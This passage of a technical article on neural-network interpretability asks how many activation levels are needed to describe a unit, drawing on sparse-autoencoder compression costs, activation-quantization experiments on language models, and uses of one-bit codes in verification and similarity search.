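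Three levels do better here. Cut-offs at 1 and 2 split h into levels with averages of 0.1, 1.5 and 2.5. Replacing each value of h with its level's average loses 3% of the variance and gives the right bit for both the unit that is on when h > 1 and the one that is on when h > 2. If activations are spread evenly over a range, k equal levels lose 1/k² of the variance, which is 25% for two levels, 6% for four and 0.4% for 16. *SpikingMamba* adopted units with three levels, along with extra paths for large values, after two levels reduced accuracy in its test.

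A formula describes some magnitudes better than any list of levels. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a bracket-counting circuit in which one channel holds the average, over the text so far, of a signal that marks open brackets. A later attention head turns this average into a yes/no signal for whether the list is nested. The levels "flat" and "nested" would fit ordinary examples, but the average also predicts that a long enough nested list should look flat, because each further token dilutes the signal. The full model made this mistake on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

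Activation ranges and weighted sums, such as those of La Rosa and colleagues and of Oikarinen and Weng, describe what a unit responds to, not how later layers use its activation, so they complement the substitution test. All four descriptions are more flexible than a bit and will fit the data they were chosen on more closely for that reason alone, so a fair comparison uses test data.

### How many levels are enough

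Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, count the cost of a description in bits. If a sparse autoencoder has D features, of which L are on for a given token, and each magnitude takes B bits, the description takes at most about

L(B + log2 D) bits.

For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with L = 65 features on per token, D = 25,000 features in total and B = 7 bits per magnitude, the description takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. About 950 of these bits identify the features that are on, and the other 455 give their magnitudes. Leaving out the magnitudes would therefore shorten the description by only about a third.

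The 7 bits were an assumption, but Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe how to find the number needed, by lowering the precision until the error exceeds a tolerance set in advance. For autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, about 5 bits per active feature (32 levels) left the reconstruction error almost unchanged. The same procedure works for a unit if the error is measured as the change in later units' bits or in the network's loss.

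Features trained to be binary may work without magnitudes. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference in reconstruction error between its two-valued code and ordinary autoencoders, but Quirke and colleagues found that binary features raised the model's loss. In both cases, the features were trained to be binary, whereas the units of an already trained network were not.

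For finished language models, the best evidence comes from quantization, which rounds activations to a limited number of levels. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, rounded the hidden state that one block of layers passes to the next, without retraining. They then tested whether the model could still copy the token that had followed the current one earlier in a random sequence. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained, as the median over four models:

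| Bits | Levels | One block rounded | That block and all later ones | The same, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 99.8% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 68% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.1% | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Rotation mixes the numbers in the list before rounding, as the Hadamard transform does in one-bit language models. The last column therefore shows how precisely the model needs to keep the whole list, not how many levels a single unit needs.

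The figures without rotation are low partly because the largest value in a token's list sets the spacing between levels for all the others. If it is 70, the 15 levels are 10 apart and everything between −5 and 5 becomes 0. This problem is especially severe for each layer's gated-unit activations, where the largest value was typically 27 to 47 times the root-mean-square value. At 4 bits, between 93% and 98% of these activations became 0, and the zeroed activations together held 19% to 31% of the sum of squares.

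Sathyanarayanan and Xu also set only the small values to 0 and left the others exact, at every multiplication by weights in two models. With the cut-off that 6-bit rounding implies, this did 53% as much damage to copying as full rounding in one model and 66% as much in the other. Weak activations that a threshold would count as off therefore matter a good deal when many are removed at once.

Rounding activations to about six bits also did little harm in other measurements. In *ResCom* (2026), Llama-3-8B with its weights already rounded had a perplexity of 6.50 with 16-bit activations, 6.55 with 6 bits and 7.71 with 4 bits. *Energy-Efficient and Dequantization-Free Q-LLMs* (2025) rounded both the weights and the activations of Llama-2-7B, and at 1 or 2 bits its perplexity rose to around 100,000. Some methods for "binary" activations in finished models use more than one bit per activation.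 *Achieving binary weight and activation for LLMs using Post-Training Quantization* (2025) writes each activation as four bits, which allows 16 levels, so 11, for instance, becomes 1, 0, 1, 1.

These figures probably overstate what a typical unit needs, since a unit could need fewer levels if they were fitted to it than if they were evenly spaced and shared by thousands of numbers. But average loss can understate the damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that well-tuned 4-bit rounding raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and lowered accuracy on factual questions by 10% to 23%. The models mostly lost rarely known facts, so a tolerance for an on/off description should limit the error in rare cases as well as on average.

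### When one bit is the better choice

A verifier such as NeuralSAT needs only one bit per ReLU unit, because its linear constraints already contain the magnitudes. Dividing activations into more levels would multiply the cases to check without strengthening the proof.

Bits also suit searches for similar cases. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, wanted to show doctors past scans that a network had processed much as it processed a new one. They fitted two bell curves to each unit's activations on a class of images and gave the unit one bit per curve, which is 1 if the activation is near that curve's centre. The most similar scans are those whose codes differ from the new scan's code in the fewest bits, which a computer can count quickly. The code only has to rank scans by similarity, so it can omit magnitudes that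 the network uses. However, Stano and colleagues define "near" as within one variance of the centre rather than one standard deviation. Multiplying a unit's activations by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the code can change even if the network's outputs don't.

An on/off description is also a good first hypothesis because it is easy to refute. If "this unit signals snow" fully describes a unit, raising its activation from just above the threshold to its usual maximum should change nothing downstream. You can run this test on a single unit in minutes, before spending time on levels, ranges or weights.
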